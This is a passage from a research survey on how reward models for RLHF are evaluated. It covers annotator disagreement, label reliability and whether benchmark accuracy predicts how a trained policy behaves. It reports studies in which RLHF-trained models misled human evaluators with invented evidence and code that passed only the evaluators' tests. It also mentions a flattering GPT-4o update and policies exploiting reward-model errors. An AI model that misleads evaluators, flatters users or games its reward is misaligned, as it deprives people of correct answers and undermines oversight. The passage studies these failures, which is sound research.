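For the specialist benchmark *LegalRewardBench* (2026), two people independently labeled a sample of legal comparisons and agreed on about 80% of them. If that sample is typical, the best possible accuracy on a single person's labels is between 80% and 89%. None of these scores is enough to predict how a policy trained on the reward model will behave.

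### When annotators want different things

The highest agreement a reward model can reach with held-out labels is the same whether 16% of the labels are mistakes or 16% of people want something else. The difference matters a lot because the model should ignore mistakes, but perhaps not the preferences of a minority.

Annotators of preference data often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that in the MultiPref dataset, annotators took opposite sides on 45.6% of examples when asked which answer was better overall. On harmlessness, their labels were fully consistent for 87.1% of examples.

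It is hard to tell from the labels alone whether such disagreement is noise or a clash of tastes. *TASTE* looked for circular majority preferences, as in the earlier example from Pukdee and colleagues. Circles appeared less often than random rankings would produce, and the paper concludes that the designers share one weak ordering and do not form factions. This conclusion is too strong, because if there were two factions, each with a consistent ranking, the majority would always follow the larger one and there would be no circles.

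When people do want different things, a single reward model has to combine their preferences somehow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how. They call anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model hidden context, and the annotator's identity is a typical example. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair equally common, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average:

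$$\mathrm{Borda}(A) = \text{average over other outputs } B \text{ of } P(A \succ B)$$

The motivating example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions, most of them from well-off families. Only low-income students benefit from hearing about the Pell Grant, a form of federal aid. Suppose 80% of users are well off, and the chatbot can give three answers with the following invented values to each group.

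| Answer | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, leaves out the grant | 3 | −10 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Detailed, explains the grant | 2 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Vague | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The answer that leaves out the grant beats each of the others 80% of the time, so the reward model ranks it first. The answer that explains the grant has a much higher average value, but comparisons don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If low-income students lost 1,000 instead of 10 when the grant was left out, every label would stay the same.

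Researchers would not detect the problem from held-out accuracy. The pooled reward model matches 80%, 80% and 100% of labels on the three possible pairs, or 87% on average, which is the highest accuracy possible for a reward model that doesn't know who is asking. Testing on new annotators from the same population would give the same result. Researchers would see the problem only if they reported accuracy separately for low-income users, which would be 33%.

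Ranking by Borda count can also contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 51% of people prefer $A$ to $B$, 60% prefer $A$ to $C$, and 99% prefer $B$ to $C$. The Borda counts are about 0.56 for $A$ and 0.74 for $B$, so the reward model ranks $B$ above $A$, although most people prefer $A$ to $B$.

Pooling does not always go wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context acts like well-behaved random noise that is the same for every output. But they also prove that no deterministic method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, and they acknowledge that catering to whoever feels most strongly has its own dangers.

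In the dataset used to test pooling, some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The jailbreak column shows how often a reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies from a chatbot.

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out helpfulness labels | Preferred the harmful reply to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness labels | 72.6% | 52.4% |
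| Trained on harmlessness labels | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Trained on both | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Trained on both, cautious version | 66.2% | 13.4% |

The cautious version learns a range of possible scores for each answer and judges the answer by the low end of that range. This nearly halved the jailbreak rate compared with ordinary pooling, but accuracy on held-out helpfulness labels was two points lower. A team that used that accuracy to choose between the two would have picked ordinary pooling, even though it is easier to jailbreak.

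### Split-half reliability

Split-half reliability is a way to check whether people's judgements would come out the same a second time, which is useful to know before testing whether a model matches them. Researchers randomly divide the annotators or the data into two halves, calculate the result from each half, and see how closely the two results match.

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe they would feel in pictured places. The average ratings from two random halves had a correlation of 0.356. Each half contains only half the ratings, so the full set is more reliable than this suggests, and a standard correction gives

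$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \times 0.356}{1 + 0.356} \approx 0.525$$

About half of the variation in the average ratings is therefore stable, and the rest would change with a new set of raters. A model that predicted the stable part exactly would correlate with the ratings at only about $\sqrt{0.525}$, or 0.72. The paper's model reached 0.26, so noisy ratings explain only some of its shortfall from a perfect correlation.

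Splitting also avoids comparing people with a majority that includes their own votes. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) had 15 people compare each pair of clips from commercial speech generators. On pairs with a clear majority, individual listeners agreed with it 76% of the time. But when the researchers split the listeners randomly into two halves, the majorities of the halves agreed on only 53% of pairs. If all 15 listeners had chosen at random, the average majority would still have been about 60%, so chance explains much of the apparent consensus. On an older dataset with more obvious audio faults, the two halves agreed 81% of the time.

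Thousands of noisy judgements can establish very precisely which option people prefer on average, even when each judgement is hard to predict. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer: before it, early in it, late in it or after it. They split 258 conversations into halves and estimated the popularity of the four positions from each. For overall preference, reliability was 0.975 when the advertisement had a label and 0.966 when it did not. Yet the best model they tested, which they had trained on other conversations from the same study, predicted only 50.5% of individual answers with the label and 55.8% without it. People could also answer that two positions were tied. Ai and colleagues note that their reliability figures do not set a ceiling on performance.

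Splitting the data by conversation tests whether the result depends on the particular conversations, but the same annotators may appear in both halves. Researchers can split by annotator instead to test whether the result depends on the particular people. Neither split shows whether one person would give the same answer on another day.

### Rewarding the annotators' mistakes

This is the only common test that uses people's own labels, and a poor score can reveal a weakness that other tests miss. A reward model that scores 95% on RewardBench but 64% on real people's preferences has such a weakness, even if some of the gap comes from disagreement among people.

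A good score shows only that the reward model predicts the labels, which may be wrong. Suppose annotators reliably choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, and such pairs make up 10% of the test. A reward model that prefers the right answer will disagree with the label on every such pair, and will score ten percentage points lower than an otherwise equal model that has learned to reward misplaced confidence. Researchers who choose the model with the higher score will therefore choose the one that repeats the annotators' mistake.

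Testing on new annotators does not reveal the original annotators' mistakes if both groups are impressed by the same things. Split-half reliability doesn't reveal them either, because a mistake that everyone makes appears in both halves and makes the labels look more reliable.

When someone can check the answer, as with arithmetic or a required word count, benchmarks that score correctness avoid this problem. They are much less useful when both answers are correct and the user prefers one. *UXBench Pro* (2026) criticises current reward-model benchmarks for mainly measuring correctness or usefulness for training rather than what different users prefer.

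## Whether a recorded label reflects what the person wants

A reward model that predicts every label correctly has learned what people want only if the labels reflect it. Annotation software records a choice for every pair, whether or not the annotator has a view. Survey researchers have studied this problem for sixty years, and *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies their methods to preference data.

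### What a label can be

People sometimes give a label without having an opinion. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave essentially random answers. People without a view still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

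People can also construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Tversky and Kahneman showed that "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices, though they mean the same thing. One annotator in the PRISM dataset scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Both reactions are evidence about the annotator, but neither is a settled opinion.

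A label can be a measurement artefact, produced by how researchers collected it. One annotator scored the same reply twice, giving it 47 and then 1. The reply merely repeated the user's words, so the annotator probably hadn't read it the first time. A label can also express a stable preference, one that lasts over time, holds when the question is reworded, fits the person's other views and predicts what they do.

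Non-attitudes distort the results mainly when people with no opinion choose based on something irrelevant, such as a familiar phrase. If they choose at random, their choices average out over many labels and do little damage.

### Asking again

Researchers can test for these possibilities by asking for the same judgement under two conditions that should not affect it. For annotator $a$, let $r_a(x,c)$ be the response to item $x$ under condition $c$. Consistency is the share of items on which the two responses are close enough:

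$$\text{consistency}_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,c_1)-r_a(x,c_2)|\le\tau\,\big]$$

The tolerance $\tau$ is zero for a choice between two answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues use 15 points for ratings out of 100. The conditions can differ in several ways:

- Researchers can repeat the item later. Large changes suggest a non-attitude.
- They can reword it without changing its meaning. Large changes suggest a constructed preference.
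- They can reverse the order of the two answers, to find annotators who favour a position. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a classic experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.
- They can ask about related items, to see whether the person takes a coherent position across them. For this test they use a correlation between responses instead of the formula above.

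A label may reflect a weak preference even if the person answers differently when asked again. Someone who weakly prefers $A$ to $B$ and chooses it 75% of the time will give the same answer twice only $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable. Telling such a preference apart from a coin flip takes many repeats, and people may remember their earlier answers.

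### Consistent misunderstandings

Suppose one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third takes it to mean practical. Each can pass every consistency test by always applying their own meaning.

The three kinds of labelling error that Chew and colleagues distinguish show why. In symbols, the label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

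$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true value and the errors come from the item ($\beta_j$), the annotator's stable tendency ($\rho_i$) and passing conditions ($\sigma_{ijt}$). Subtracting one occasion from another gives

$$Y_{ij1} - Y_{ij2} = \sigma_{ij1} - \sigma_{ij2}$$

Comparing two labels that the same annotator gave the same item can't reveal a tendency that affects both labels equally. In one example, an annotator without medical knowledge twice marks a true claim about vitamin D as false, so the comparison doesn't detect the error. It also misses the bias of annotators who are always impressed by long answers.

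Researchers have to compare people with one another or talk to them to find different readings of "helpful". In one method, called differential item functioning, they look for items that groups answer differently even though the groups are otherwise alike on what the items are meant to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria. Interviews can distinguish someone who values information above comfort from someone who thinks the instructions asked for information, even if their labels are identical.

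### How often people contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of at least 15 points between their ratings as inconsistent.

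| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity required (1 is identical) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of ratings compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |

One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The percentages are much less reliable than the examples. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt was the same but the chatbot's answer differed, so the person may have liked one answer better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs one counts. An appendix that uses a wider pool of PRISM ratings reports about 55% at the same similarity threshold.

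The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. The 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one of the four, for example, one prompt asked about gaining the trust of children under 12 online and the other asked about teenagers. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings, people rated the more harmful prompt higher, as the researchers expected.

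The three pairs of prompts judged equivalent give a better test. On these, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The group as a whole rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, so people may have noticed a real difference in meaning.

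Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given different scores to an identical prompt and answer from the same model. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 a real but unsettled preference. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, partly because they considered whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently. Because they chose only inconsistent cases, the proportions can't be used to estimate how common each category is among labels in general.

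### Does inconsistency change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. In the appendix, however, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3%, compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% figure matches these results only if one adds the two counts.

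Even 11.3% probably overstates the effect on ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, where small changes easily flip the verdict. They aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases judgements of harm towards leniency. But for this analysis they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. Prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who distinguishes carefully between them may therefore look less consistent than someone who rates everything about a worrying topic near 100.

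### Objections

Inattention probably doesn't explain all of the annotators' inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. But inattention is hard to rule out for greetings, where people have the least reason to concentrate, and many of the clearest non-attitudes come from greetings.

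Another objection is that a richer statistical model could account for the inconsistency, for instance by giving each annotator a separate level of reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that researchers should treat the kinds of label differently, discarding non-attitudes but fixing the instructions that produced artefacts. They also point to the bias towards leniency, which ordinary noise models do not include. This second reply is weaker, because a model could easily include a term for each person's leniency, and a constant leniency cancels out in a choice between two answers.

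They leave open whether filtering or reweighting labels would produce a better reward model. They estimate that testing for the problem by repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling project would add about $250 to the cost.

### Do people stand by their choices?

Most reward models learn from choices between answers, which can be steadier than ratings. Someone in a bad mood may score both answers 20 points lower and still choose the same one.

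In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to stored information about them and one without. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Chose the same answer again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
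| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, since a smaller gap in reward makes a choice less repeatable. The low figure for slight preferences therefore does not show that people had no preference. Some people may also have moved to "about the same", which is a smaller change than reversing their choice. With so few repeats, the difference in repeatability between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance.

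The researchers then tested reward models only on the 291 of 821 usable judgements where the preference was strong. This makes the labels more reliable, but the results give little evidence about the close judgements that made up most of the data.

Wu tested how firmly people hold a choice they have just made. Fifty people chose between AI answers and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as though the person had chosen it, and people missed 91% of these swaps. One participant picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it said Lucifer was a planet.

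Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences during annotation. The result is suggestive, but the page showed only one answer, so people had to remember the text to notice a swap. Someone can choose an answer for good reasons and then forget which one they chose. The 91% is also not an estimate of how many ordinary labels are wrong, because annotation software doesn't normally swap people's choices.

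### Approval against known answers

Consistency tests cannot show whether a stable label is right. When a task has a known answer, researchers can check directly whether people approve of correct outputs.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used reading questions and programming problems. Each reading question had two choices, and readers without a time limit had determined which was correct. A program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, which averaged 34. Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, then had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program.

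For the reading task, the reward came from either a general model of chatbot users' preferences or a model trained on judgements of arguments about similar questions. For the programming task, the policy earned a reward by passing the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

RLHF barely improved correctness, but people approved more outputs and made more mistakes. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

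| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. Evaluators used the full three minutes for reading and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazier.

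Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary RLHF, but that claim is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that training had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to 482. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so the policy could still learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to answer correctly.

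Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward. They supplied the full stories, used a newer base model and made a few other changes. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, quotes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that RLHF software commonly cuts text short, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because real people can't check a long article in a few minutes. That is a fair point about people, but someone who has the story can still check a quotation in three minutes, which is impossible for a reward model without the story.

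Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The study's measurements still show that people's approval can rise while correctness stays flat, but not how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result is less affected because training cut short only about a third of the problems, but nobody has rerun the experiment with that fixed. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 is a related case.

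### Experts who check non-experts

Researchers can also use experts to find out how far non-experts' judgements go wrong. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) proposed using tasks at which experts succeed but unaided non-experts and current AI systems fail. Non-experts supervise or question the AI system with whatever help the researchers want to test, and experts judge the result only at the end. Researchers call this sandwiching, because the system's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

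In a first trial, Bowman and colleagues used the answer keys of two question-answering benchmarks in place of the experts. They found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) offer a less encouraging explanation in *Confirmation bias*. They reanalysed the data and found that, on one of the two benchmarks, people who had longer conversations with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Perhaps people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the assistant. Suppose the assistant is right 70% of the time, both overall and on the questions a person can't answer. Someone who knows 20% of the answers and copies the rest would score $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7$, or 76%, and so beat the assistant without catching any of its mistakes by questioning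 it.

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, which few of them could answer. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to a language model that scored 75% by itself, so they would have done better by copying its answers. When people first read arguments for both answers, they did better on questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were wrong.

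Non-experts may still help where a model is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had people check whether statements were accurate, with different kinds of AI help. The model did better than people when its confidence was high but worse when it was low, so giving people only the low-confidence statements could work better than relying on either alone.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) comes closer to testing what someone wants. A non-expert user guides a model in writing a design document for software the user cannot fully specify, and an expert evaluates how well the document matches the user's intent. This requires a separate record of that intent, which is usually missing when people use a chatbot.

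### Questions of value

When a task has a known answer, researchers can reasonably assume that the person wants the correct one, so they know the target before they look at the label. But a user asking whether an elderly parent should move into a care home may not have decided how to weigh safety against independence. An expert can correct the user's beliefs about costs and medical risks, but the expert's view of that trade-off is not evidence of the user's view.

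Error rates from checkable tasks may therefore be too high or too low for questions of value. They may be too high because people don't need three minutes and a reference text to know that a poem bores them. They may be too low because non-attitudes and constructed preferences are probably more common on unfamiliar moral questions than on reading tests, and researchers cannot detect them with an answer key. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that, for tasks people struggle to evaluate, researchers must choose a suitable target as well as check that a method reaches it.

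A person's own judgement after more time and better information is an imperfect standard for checking a label, because on a question of value the extra time may change what they want, rather than bring them closer to an existing answer as it should in a reading test. Researchers would also have to decide how much time to allow, which facts to provide and whose arguments to include. These are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and different choices could lead the same person to different considered preferences.

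## Whether accuracy on fixed pairs predicts the behaviour of the optimised model

A policy can behave badly even when the labels record what people want and its reward model picks the labelled winner in nearly every held-out pair. Tien and colleagues found this with a feeding robot that moved the spoon past the patient's mouth. The held-out pairs are a fixed sample, but optimisation searches for whatever the reward model scores highest, including answers it overrates, so a mistake too rare to affect the accuracy can determine what the policy does.

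### How optimisation finds a rare error

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a policy can choose among three answers to a prompt. The reward model's score is 60% acceptability, which is what matters, and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
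|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If researchers draw pairs of different answers from this policy, about 92% of the pairs compare the good answer with the mediocre one. The reward model ranks those pairs correctly and misranks the other 8%, which all contain the bad answer, so its held-out accuracy is about 92%.

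The next table shows the best policy under the penalised objective, where a smaller $\beta$ means heavier optimisation.

| $\beta$ | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
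| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Light optimisation helps, because it mainly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Heavy optimisation makes the policy worse than it was before optimisation, while the average reward keeps rising. The reward model is still 92% accurate on the original pairs, but its accuracy is close to zero on pairs drawn from the policy at $\beta = 0.005$, nearly all of which compare the good answer with the bad one.

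### How well accuracy predicts the result

The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how a reward model's accuracy relates to the behaviour of the model optimised against it. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured accuracy as how often a proxy agreed with the gold model on pairs of answers from RewardBench.

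They then optimised a policy against each reward model, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. They measured success by the share of the possible improvement that the proxy delivered:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies were optimised, one against the proxy and one against the gold model. A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model.

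Accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. The paper calls the relation weak, which is a little harsh, but accuracy accounts for only about 57% of the variation for best-of-n and 41% for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. The correlations may also be higher than developers should expect, because these ten reward models differed mainly in how many random errors their labels contained. Public reward models also differ in their training data and underlying models, so they are more likely to have systematic errors of their own.

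Changing the test pairs can make accuracy more informative. In this experiment, testing the reward model on answers from the policy to be optimised raised the rank correlation slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the answers mattered more. The most informative pairs for PPO set a top answer against a middling one, while those for best-of-n set a middling answer against a poor one. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so it matters more whether the reward model can tell very good answers from fairly good ones. Collecting more answers per prompt also helped, even with the same annotation budget.

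That experiment used a reward model in place of people throughout. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people vote on the trained policies instead. They trained a policy with each of nine public reward models to find out which measurements on their benchmark, PPE, predict a good policy. The human part of PPE contains 16,038 choices by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models.

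The starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers took the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the winner and an answer of randomly chosen rank as the loser, then trained a copy of the policy on these pairs with DPO. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

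Accuracy on the human pairs predicted the votes better than any other measure of agreement with people. The paper reports a correlation of 0.77 for its evaluations overall. This rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average, which makes sense if a policy exploits weak spots. The accuracy of a reward model's overall ranking of 20 chatbots barely predicted the votes. A reward model can get that ranking right while making many mistakes on individual pairs, because the mistakes average out.

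Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and in such a narrow group other differences between models can easily matter more, so the result doesn't mean that a low score is a good sign. Still, a developer who used RewardBench scores to choose among the leading models would have chosen badly.

The result for accuracy is encouraging but imprecise. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had tried many measurements. The policies' scores were also close, ranging from 1172 to 1216. On the usual Elo scale, the best policy would win about 56% of comparisons with the worst. The test pairs and the votes came from the same website, so a shared taste for certain styles may have strengthened the correlation, which weakened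 slightly when the researchers adjusted the votes for style.

The optimisation in this experiment was also mild. The starting policy wrote all the answers before training began, so the reward models never scored output from a policy that had already shifted towards answers they overrate. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO, which generates new answers throughout training, may require different qualities in a reward model.

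### The size of the score gaps

Held-out accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, but reinforcement learning depends on it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. These methods sample answers and make the ones that score above average more likely. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each answer $y$, and no KL penalty, the size of the push is

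$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose three equally likely answers score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The push towards the best one is $0.4/3$, or about 0.13. If they score 0.504, 0.500 and 0.496, the ranking is the same but the push is 100 times weaker.

Multiplying every score by 100 would fix this example, and researchers often do put reward models on a common scale. But a common scale is not enough if a reward model saves its large gaps for answers that the policy hardly ever gives and bunches the likely answers together. What matters is the reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the answers the policy currently gives. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

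$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. For the simplified policy, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at improving true quality than one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one good answer a far higher score than everything else. It misranks the rest, but the policy quickly learns to give the good answer.

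Their experiments used a small language model as the policy and treated the scores of a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth was 100% accurate, but it improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

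The negative correlation arises partly because the researchers built the sixth model to be accurate but to move the policy slowly. They do not conclude that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy affects whether the policy moves in a good direction, while variance affects how fast it moves. With longer training, policies trained on the less accurate models stopped improving sooner and could get worse.

The same reward model can also give widely different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models and found that the best one depended on the policy being trained, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

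### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. It also chooses only among answers sampled from the starting policy. Both facts help explain why accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts PPO results.

Malik and colleagues found the same difference with RewardBench 2. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven existing tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

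RewardBench 2 then used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO, starting each time from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies that averaged around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced noticeably worse policies than that. Their developers had built them from a different version of the language model than the one used for the policy, though both versions came from the same Llama base model and differed only in later training. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO.

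Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own language model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the finished one. They do not establish why it matters that the reward model and the policy share a lineage. One possibility is that a reward model separates the answers of an unrelated policy less clearly, which would lower the reward variance. Malik and colleagues also reported each reward model's best result across several training settings and stopping points, which would hide any decline later in training.

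Other teams have seen similar accuracy lead to different policies. In *R-Align* (2026), two language models used as judges scored similarly on three benchmarks. A policy trained with one kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, while a policy trained with the other collapsed, although its reward kept rising. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily give a better chatbot, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. For example, its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

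Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* that their reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters scored similarly on preference tests, but that the larger one trained better policies. Averaged over 20 tests, the advantage was 3.6 points for a Llama policy and 1.9 for a large Qwen policy, but only about half a point for the other two policies.

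Ordinary accuracy gives every misranked pair the same weight, though some mistakes hardly affect training and some even help it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) instead weights mistakes by how much they would harm policy gradient training. The resulting scores usually predict the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy does, but the relation can still be weak.

### When the more accurate judge trains the lower-rated policy

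In most of these studies, accuracy is a poor guide because similar scores lead to different results. In the story-writing experiment described earlier, Raychev and colleagues found cases where higher accuracy went with worse results. The experiment compared judges that give an immediate verdict with judges that reason first. A gold model with 32 billion parameters supplied the labels for judges with 0.6 to 14 billion. At every size, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on pairs of human-written stories.

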